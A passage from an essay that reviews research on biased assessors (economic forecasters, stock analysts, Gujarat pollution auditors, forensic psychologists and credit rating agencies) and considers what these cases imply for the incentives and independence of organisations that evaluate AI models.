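Laster and colleagues reasoned that if publicity drives exaggeration, forecasters whose employers need publicity most should stray furthest from the consensus (the mean forecast). They collected 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, were on average 0.37 percentage points from the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, were 0.82 points away. Banks stayed close to the consensus, and securities firms fell in between.

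Staying near the consensus would have made most of these firms more accurate. Of the 38 with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and the typical error of the consensus was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Independent forecasters had the largest errors. But a forecast's distance from the consensus doesn't measure its error. Independents might have had worse models or stronger opinions, and the type of employer explained only a tenth of the variation in boldness.

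Ehrbeck and Waldmann ran a version of the error test on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. Laster and colleagues report that in this test, a forecast 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) higher relative to the previous month's consensus went with an error 5.6 to 7.9 basis points larger. The actual rate was therefore only about 2 to 4 basis points higher for every 10 in the forecast. This slope of 0.2 to 0.4 indicates much stronger exaggeration than in the running example.

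Ehrbeck and Waldmann doubted that any strategy could explain this and thought overconfidence was a better explanation. Forecasters who stray from the consensus make larger errors and behave like less capable forecasters, so they seem to damage their reputations in two ways. Laster and colleagues reply that forecasters build a name by being right when few others are, which can make up for many larger errors. The differences between employers support their account, since there is no obvious reason why economists at industrial firms should be less overconfident. But overconfident economists may be more likely to start their own firms.

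Marinovic and colleagues estimated their combined model on 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecast would have given it 0.13. The estimated concern for reputation was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The estimates rest on only 33 yearly outcomes, treat them as independent, and assume that all forecasters began each year with the same expectations. If their expectations differed, some of the apparent exaggeration was ordinary disagreement.

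In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied the same magazine's survey and found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established, which fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation".

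### Named and anonymous surveys

If forecasters exaggerate to build a reputation, they should stop when their forecasts are anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies its participants only by code numbers. Croushore explained in 1993 that this anonymity lets economists predict what they believe without fearing the consequences of a mistake. He also gave the usual objection, that forecasters may take less care when nobody holds them accountable.

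Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's analysis on this survey and got contradictory results. Stark pointed to a methodological difference between the two surveys and proposed a more general theory to explain both results. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the study as confirmation that anonymous forecasters face similar incentives to named ones. That is hard to reconcile with the contradiction Stark reported, which would naturally suggest that anonymity had removed the incentive to exaggerate.

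Other surveys suggest that anonymity isn't the main reason for the disagreement. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) examined two decades of forecasts by the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel. The newspaper prints the forecasters' names and employers. Independent forecasters again made more extreme forecasts than those at financial institutions, but forecasters did not become more extreme with age. Mitchell and Pearce also cite a study that found the same pattern in the Livingston survey, which doesn't name respondents. The employer effect therefore appears whether or not forecasters are named, while Lamont's age effect did not appear in a named survey or in unnamed ones.

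One possible reason is that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for the public, as people in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues. Preparing a second, more honest set takes effort and brings no benefit. The anonymous Philadelphia forecasts were, if anything, more spread out than those in the named survey that Marinovic and colleagues used for comparison. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a company that leaves an evaluator's name out of a system card shouldn't expect a franker report, at least when the evaluator is also writing for other readers.

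### Stock analysts

Analysts who forecast company earnings have left a much larger record. Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, found that they exaggerate their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4 on average. At that rate, an analyst whose honest forecast was 5 cents a share above the consensus would publish one about 12 cents above it. A pure contest would produce a factor that large if analysts' private information warranted a weight of only about 0.14, close to the figure for the *Business Week* economists.

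Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati reached a similar conclusion in 2006 with a simpler test. An honest forecast should be too high about half the time, whether it is above or below what people expected. Analysts' forecasts were exaggerated, since those above expectations were too high more than half the time and those below were too low more than half the time.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that less experienced analysts herd more. This does not necessarily contradict Zitzewitz, because they compared analysts with one another, while Zitzewitz compared them with an honest benchmark. Young analysts can stay closer to the consensus than older ones and still exaggerate. Shading also does not explain every difference between age groups. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen's summary of the 2000 study, older analysts are less accurate because they publish earlier, when less information is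 available.

Recommendations to buy or sell shares may differ from earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim studied recommendations on 5,714 firms from 1993 to 2005. Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) reports that investors reacted more strongly to recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to those that moved toward it. Jegadeesh and Kim concluded that analysts herd and that investors allow for it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from share prices rather than analysts' errors, but a real difference is plausible. When a company announces its earnings, anyone can see which forecast came closest, but no similar event settles whether a recommendation was right, so analysts have less to gain from being right alone.

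Some analysts may have a third motive, to please the companies they cover. Hong and Kubik found in 2003 that analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. Marinovic and colleagues list several explanations for analysts' optimism from the literature, including their need for inside information from the companies, which AI evaluators also need. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts overweight their private information on average, and do so more when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. A contest alone would produce equal exaggeration in both directions. Averaging favourable and unfavourable forecasts together would hide this difference, so an error test on AI evaluators should examine reassuring and alarming reports separately.

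The evidence for why forecasters exaggerate is weaker than the evidence that they do. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts*, tried to separate analysts' influence on one another from news that reached them all at once. When one analyst's new forecast differed from another's latest, the other revised toward it by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. They found no evidence that career concerns drove analysts to herd or to do the opposite. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that studies imitation more directly by randomly varying the information available to people forecasting earnings.

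### Which AI evaluators are in a contest

A forecasting contest needs several people answering the same question, an answer that eventually becomes public, and a reward that goes mostly to the winner. Few AI evaluations meet all three conditions. The closest are probably tests of a newly released model on a well-defined task, where several organisations measure roughly the same thing and journalists may write about only one of them.

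The press can also reward evaluators for publishing first or for reporting the starkest result. Rushing to publish first leaves less time for testing, and hurried tests usually make a model look weaker than it is. Rewarding the starkest result favours findings furthest from what was expected, whether or not they later prove right.

Laster and colleagues call something close to this second case the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the desktop card index in which journalists kept their contacts. Some forecasters may cultivate an extreme position so that reporters will call whenever they need an optimist or a pessimist. Such a forecaster doesn't need to be right but should always err on the same side, whereas a forecaster in a contest should exaggerate good and bad news alike. An AI evaluator known for alarming results could also be consistently one-sided without having slanted anything, if it works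 only on dangers and chooses the models most likely to show them.

If evaluators behave like the economists, those with most reason to exaggerate are small, young organisations that need public attention to win clients or donors. Apollo Research lists press coverage among its achievements, which shows that such rewards exist in AI evaluation, but not that Apollo exaggerated to get them. An evaluator that reports privately to a government or a company is more like an economist at an industrial firm, whose main reader has to act on the forecast and will notice if it was wrong. That reader may still prefer a particular answer, in which case the evaluator's fee or access influences its report more than any contest for attention does.

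Testing these guesses would require a record of claims precise enough to score, such as "the model will solve 22 of these 40 tasks" or "there is a 30% chance that outsiders will bypass this safeguard within a month". "The model shows concerning capabilities" is too vague. Someone would have to write down the expected answer before the evaluator reported, perhaps by surveying researchers or asking the company for its own prediction. A different organisation would then have to establish the correct answer by re-testing the same version of the model, with ample time. Public collections of benchmark scores could supply some of these second measurements, but they don't show what people expected.

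The record should include unpublished reports too. Otherwise, an evaluator that published only its most surprising findings, but reported each one honestly, would have a slope of 1 and pass the test.

With the numbers in the running example, about 30 independent claims would give a four-in-five chance of detecting herding at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the milder exaggeration produced by a contest would take about 140. Forty claims about a single model would provide much less evidence than forty independent ones, because one mistake in setting up the model could affect them all.

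## Who hires the assessor: pollution auditors in Gujarat and forensic psychologists

A factory that hires someone to measure its pollution usually wants a low number, whereas a forecaster's customers mostly want an accurate one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have hired such auditors since 1996, when the state's High Court began to require yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their readings.

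### Auditors who worked for the plants

Under the old system, each plant chose a private audit firm and negotiated the price. The auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, to take air and water samples. They sent their report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, and they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. They could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

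Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements and making up the readings. The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. The industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them, but it lost the case.

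Plants still had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. An audit firm could therefore attract clients by building a reputation for leniency.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, a random 233 plants moved to a new system and 240 stayed on the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

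- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-test but not the dates.
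- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also learned from the re-tests what the plants were really emitting. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants on the old system. The researchers didn't warn those plants' auditors that re-tests were possible, and they didn't give the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

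A re-test is an imperfect measure of what the auditor should have found. Emissions vary from day to day. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their cleaning equipment for the visit, so an honest audit could show less pollution than a surprise re-test. But plants on the new system had at least as much reason to do this, so it can't explain why their auditors reported more pollution.

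### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% exceeded it. When the colleges re-tested, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the re-tests didn't. Both would have bunched if plants were spending just enough on pollution control to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. Honest caution doesn't explain the bunching either, because an auditor who distrusted a reading might adjust it toward the level typical of such plants, which was over the limit.

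Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than there were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit took less work than sampling properly and documenting a very low one. Auditors therefore probably reported some of the false readings to save effort, with no benefit to the client.

Across all the pollutants, the two systems compared as follows:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
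|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, re-tests | 19% | 14% |
| Extra compliant readings in audits compared with re-tests, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average audit reading compared with re-test, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just inside the limit. The 0.30 in the last row is a large gap because plants' emissions varied so much. For biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water, it is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

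Plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants on the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit could therefore ignore an honest report.

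### Which change mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It still narrows down the explanations, because some audit firms (nine in the first year, fifteen in the second) worked under both systems at once.

The same auditor was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant on the new system than at one on the old system. Across all auditors the difference was 15 points, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Extra money for equipment and staff does not alone explain it either, because that would have improved a firm's work at both kinds of plant. The evidence is weaker when the comparison uses only readings that the colleges re-tested. In those readings, the same auditors understated pollution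 by 0.15 standard deviations less at plants on the new system, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants on the new system drifted down through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing, and other things changed with the new audit year. Auditors were assigned to new plants, and the researchers showed each of them how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. Learning that score might have improved an auditor's work even without a bonus.

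The re-tests may also have improved reporting on their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms' old-system plants began to be re-tested too. Firms that had recently had such a re-test reported more accurately at old-system plants afterwards, presumably because they now thought another was possible.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work better together. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the re-tests. Without any checks, auditors could simply keep a higher fee or return it to the plant. Randomly assigned auditors would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test those combinations.

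### The auditors who stayed honest

Reputation worked in more than one direction in this market. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the 17 audit firms whose work for old-system plants they could check. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm's reports were 1.5 standard deviations too low, while a few firms seemed accurate.

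The accurate firms survived in a market where most clients wanted low pollution readings, and they may have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although the difference could be due to chance because there were so few firms. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired respected auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. The head of the regulator told them that the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

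So a reputation for accuracy had some value to clients with little to hide, but not enough to make most auditors report accurately, because dirty plants could hire someone else. A company confident in its AI model might likewise want a demanding evaluator. Honest evaluators could then stay in business while the riskiest models went to lenient evaluators.

### The same offender, scored for two sides

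An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but forensic psychologists, who assess people for the courts, may favour the side that hired them without realising it. Some US states can confine a sex offender in a psychiatric hospital after his prison sentence if experts consider him likely to reoffend. At the trials that decide this, each side often hires its own expert, and both experts score the offender on the same standard instruments.

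*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes an earlier study of 23 such trials in Texas, in which prosecution experts gave much higher psychopathy scores than defence experts. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that this could mean that experts come to favour the side that pays them, or that lawyers pick experts who already favour their side.

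To separate the two, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in an experiment published in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The experts attended a free course on two instruments. About three weeks later they came back for what they thought was paid consulting on a large legal case, at up to $400 for the day. A retired lawyer met them for 15 minutes. He told a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Then everyone scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth. Four participants guessed that the case was fake, and the researchers dropped their scores.

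The instruments left different amounts of room for judgment. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which is scored out of 40, evaluators rate traits such as glibness or superficial charm. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual or violent offence, is more structured.

On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. Short gives the effect sizes, which are the gap between the two sides' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, as 0.55 to 0.85. On the Static-99R they were 0.14 to 0.42, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert 73% of the time at an effect size of 0.85, 54% at 0.14, and 50% if there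 were no effect.

These results fit the idea that assessors shade their findings more when they have more room for judgment, but the experiment didn't vary judgment alone, because the instruments also measure different things.

Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, and these experts disagreed widely even within a side. Given the average gap of three points and the effect size of about 0.7, scores varied enough that about 16% of pairs would show a gap of more than six points in that direction without any allegiance.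 By this estimate, allegiance nearly doubled the number of large gaps, which is still a serious effect in a courtroom.

### Bias without evident dishonesty

Nothing suggests that most of these experts were lying. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), the effect did not come from a few extreme scorers, and the researchers found no trait that predicted who would be swayed. When they showed participants the results, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts blamed younger ones.

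The cause is less certain than the effect. The lawyer hinted at more work if the consultation went well, so money could have swayed the experts as well as loyalty to their side. He also told the defence group that not every sex offender is really a high risk, and the prosecution group that the offenders the prosecution brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. An honest expert who believed him might have scored an ambiguous file differently for that reason alone. Because every expert worked for one side or the other, the experiment also can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

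Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation for this experiment's results, but selection does happen in real cases. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases and more likely to refuse such cases.

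Later studies have found allegiance harder to produce and to remove. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in the field a summary of a child abuse case, and told each of them that either the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. A structured method for weighing rival explanations made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe another team's experiment, in which letters from opposing lawyers produced no allegiance.

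Reminding experts of their duties may not help much either. Short gave some participants a statement of an expert witness's duties, but they sided with the defence as much as those who hadn't seen the statement. With only 38 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI companies usually choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and they also control access to the model. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but a company can still choose a different evaluator next time. The Gujarat experiment stopped plants from both choosing and paying their auditors, so we can't tell from it how much refusing payment achieves by itself.

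Bunching is harder to look for in AI evaluation because most tests have no fixed legal limit. Some companies set their own thresholds, and an evaluator could stop improving its tools while a model's score was still just below one. Detecting this would require many scores from different models, and re-tests for comparison. The thresholds would also have to be fixed in advance, because if a company can move the threshold after seeing the score, the reports needn't bunch at all. If the bunching were as extreme as in Gujarat (73% of reports just below the limit, against 19% of re-tests), about a dozen independent reports and as many re-tests would usually be enough. If it were 30% against 19%, it would take about 240 of each.

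AI also has few qualified evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than the new system could use. The colleges that did the re-tests did not compete with the auditors for the same plants. In AI, an organisation able to re-test a frontier model may compete with the first evaluator or depend on the same company for access. An evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need such time to get started.

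The lack of a settled instrument probably matters most for evaluations that depend on judgment. Counting the tasks a model solved is closer to scoring the Static-99R. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception, or whether a company's safety argument is convincing, is closer to scoring the PCL-R, so the forensic results suggest looking for allegiance in those judgments first.

Better scoring rules may only move the bias from the scoring to the interpretation. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 experts for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*. They found that how the experts reported and interpreted scores on the Static-99R, the more structured instrument, depended on which side they usually worked for. AI evaluators have similar freedom when they choose a threshold or word a result.

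Courts tend to hear from both sides' experts, whereas a company's system card usually presents only evaluators the company chose. But an evaluator's allegiance may not be to the company. If its staff and donors expect AI to be dangerous, it may feel allegiance to them, and its reports could exaggerate the danger just as sincerely.

Reputation could matter more when there are few evaluators, because a company that wants a credible report has fewer places to go. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, even when the firms they audit hire them. But they add that recent US history suggests concentration isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The markets they have in mind include credit rating, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

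## Credit rating agencies: reputation against fees

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began grading American railroad bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors in a book, and the firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch soon did the same. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, instead of investors. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, give the photocopier as one reason, since it let investors read the books without buying them.

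An issuer usually pays one fee for the assessment and a second if it wants the agency to publish the rating. On a $200 million ten-year bond, the fee is about $80,000 to $100,000. An issuer that dislikes its rating can decline to pay the second fee and try another agency.

The agencies defended themselves by arguing that no fee could be worth losing their reputation. Issuers pay for a good rating because investors who believe it will accept a lower interest rate. If investors stopped believing an agency, issuers would have no reason to hire it. For a long time, events seemed to support this argument. The economist Lawrence White reminded the US Senate that the agencies had charged issuers since the early 1970s, decades before the serious problems appeared.

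Those problems came from structured products. A bank pools thousands of mortgages or other debts and sells the income from them in slices, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of structured products had the highest rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. During the subprime crisis, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches.

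### This year's fee and next year's income

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether concern for reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. In their model, a single agency learns whether a product is sound and then rates it. A product with a low rating never reaches the market, so the agency earns a fee only when it gives a high rating. The agency may be committed to the truth, or it may give whatever rating earns it the most over time. Investors can judge which kind it is only from its record.

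As a simplified example, suppose a rating agency that rates honestly earns an average of $100 million a year, $80 million from ordinary bonds and $20 million from one complex product. The product is sound half the time, and then the agency collects $40 million for rating it. Otherwise the agency gives it a low rating and collects nothing for it.

This year's product is bad. If the agency gives it a high rating anyway, it collects the $40 million, but there is a one-in-five chance that the product fails, investors find out, and all the agency's business disappears from next year on. If each year of delay cuts the value of a dollar by a fifth, the business it puts at risk is worth $400 million today. In general, inflating the rating pays if

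fee > chance of exposure × present value of future income.

Here the right-hand side is $80 million, twice the fee, so the agency does better by being honest.

Now suppose the agency still earns $100 million a year, but $60 million of it comes from complex products, so the fee for a high rating is $120 million. The expected loss is still $80 million, so inflating the rating is profitable. The fee and the expected loss are equal when complex products supply 40% of income. A larger agency has just as much reason to inflate ratings, because doubling both lines of business would double the fee and the expected loss.

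Mathis and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model. Reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If rating these products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

A good reputation makes inflating ratings more tempting because it raises the fee an agency can charge. Suppose investors are still unsure about an agency, so it can charge only $40 million for a high rating this year. If it stays honest, it expects to charge $120 million from next year. Inflating now would earn $40 million and put at least $80 million at risk, so the agency waits. By next year investors trust it enough to make lying profitable, but until then its record is the same as that of an agency that would never lie.

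Lukyanov and Vlasova predicted the reverse, that the most respected experts would be the most cautious. The expert in their model has only a reputation to lose, whereas a rating agency can trade its reputation for fees.

As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. Sincere optimism could also have caused this rise. Fitch's model, for example, assumed that house prices would keep rising, and Jeon and Lovo note that the model would break down if prices fell by 2%.

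Griffin and Tang's findings on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts from different borrowers, are harder to explain by optimism alone. The two researchers compared agencies' published ratings with the output of the agencies' own models. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, report that the agencies' adjustments to the model output were overwhelmingly upward, and that these adjustments widened the AAA tranche by 6% in 2003 and 18.2% in 2007. The adjustments probably weren't correcting the models' mistakes, because larger ones were associated with more downgrades later.

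Griffin and Tang also found that within one agency, the division that rated new CDOs used more generous assumptions than the division that monitored them after they were sold. The monitoring division had less to gain from pleasing issuers.

### Investors who take ratings at face value

The fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating depends on how many investors will believe it. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who don't take those incentives into account.

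Suppose there are 100 investors. Without a rating, each will buy one unit of a security for $8, so the issuer raises $800. An investor who believes a high rating will buy two units at $10 each. If the agency gives everything a high rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse the higher price. With 60 trusting investors, the issuer raises $1,200, so it would pay up to $400 for the rating. With 80, it raises $1,600 and would pay up to $800. An agency that expected to lose $500 through damage to its reputation would rate honestly in the first case and inflate the rating in the second.

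The expected damage to the agency's reputation depends on the chance of exposure. In this model, this chance is the accuracy of the agency's finding multiplied by the chance that a bad security defaults. If the finding is right 90% of the time and 30% of bad securities default, the chance of exposure is 27%. Better methods make exposure more likely, because a security the agency finds to be bad is then more likely to be bad. But they also make a high rating more valuable to trusting investors, so they don't guarantee more honest ratings.

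Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be most inflated in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer securities default. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that also includes competition to hire analysts.

Some investors rely on ratings because the rules give them little choice. US regulators began using ratings to assess banks' bond holdings in the 1930s, and later rules steered money market funds and insurers toward highly rated securities. A fund manager who is allowed to buy only such bonds needs the rating even if he doubts it. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognized a smaller agency, DBRS. Recognition presumably didn't change DBRS's skill, but research that Jeon and Lovo cite found that the yields on bonds it rated changed, most strongly around the grade at which many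 of the rules apply.

Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings did more to distort them than who pays for them. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, although issuers can still hide ratings they have bought.

### Shopping among honest agencies

Issuers can mislead investors by hiding less favorable ratings, even if every agency reports honestly. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp assume that each agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the issuer sees several and publishes only the best.

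Suppose a simple security is worth 100 and two agencies' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 2. The higher of the two will average about 101. If the security is complex and the standard deviation is 20, the higher estimate will average about 111. With three agencies, the highest will average about 117. Each agency's estimates still average 100, so anyone who could see all of them would find no bias.

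Issuers had been free to shop for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that they had little reason to until securities became complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. Shopping could therefore have been harmless for decades. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from.

Investors could correct for ratings shopping if they knew how many agencies an issuer had approached. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and said the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

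The evidence suggests that ratings shopping occurred but was not universal. Jeon and Lovo describe a study by Benmelech and Dlugosz of tranches from one class of CDOs. Tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded than those with several, as one would expect if issuers had hidden the less favourable ratings. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

Paying the agency in advance, whatever rating it gives, would solve only part of the problem. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached such an agreement with the three main agencies. Bolton and colleagues find that, in their model, upfront payment removes the incentive to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to shop for favorable ones. They would therefore also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less work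 into its ratings. The Gujarat experiment, which also paid auditors a flat fee, used re-tests to guard against this.

### Three changes in the ratings market

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's before and after S&P's switch. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

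Something else could have changed S&P's standards in 1974, but it would have to have affected S&P and not Moody's, and only certain bonds. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave higher ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, as measured by a larger expected fee or a weaker borrower. Comparing the two agencies can't show whose ratings were more accurate, because S&P could have been too harsh before 1974.

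The effect of competition is less clear. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the ratings issued by the two larger agencies as Fitch grew into a serious rival. Their ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. The last result matters most because higher ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer.

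Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a memo describing how issuers in some sectors gave their business to whichever agency demanded the least protection against losses for its highest rating. But when S&P began rating insurers, which only A. M. Best had rated before, it applied stricter standards than Best did. Jeon and Lovo cite this as evidence against a general race to the bottom. A stricter entrant may be able to attract customers if they have something to gain from a demanding rating, as some of the cleaner plants in Gujarat did.

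Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors, seems to have improved S&P's ratings. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and changes in the ratings contained more information. Issuers were still paying S&P, so a change in fees can't explain the improvement. The most likely explanation is that investors could now check S&P's ratings against a second opinion, which made a lax rating more damaging to S&P's reputation. However, Egan-Jones presumably didn't choose firms at random, and whatever drew its attention to a firm could have drawn S&P's too.

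Charging investors doesn't by itself produce better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several grades at once. If Xia is right, S&P's accuracy may be partly due to Egan-Jones, in which case comparing the two would understate the harm that issuer payment does on its own.

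Investors also have preferences about ratings, since a downgrade reduces the value of bonds they already own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position in a company biased participants' ratings, though less so if the company's investors were sophisticated. Chinese agencies may soon provide more evidence. They began to pilot investor-paid ratings after several top-rated companies defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025).

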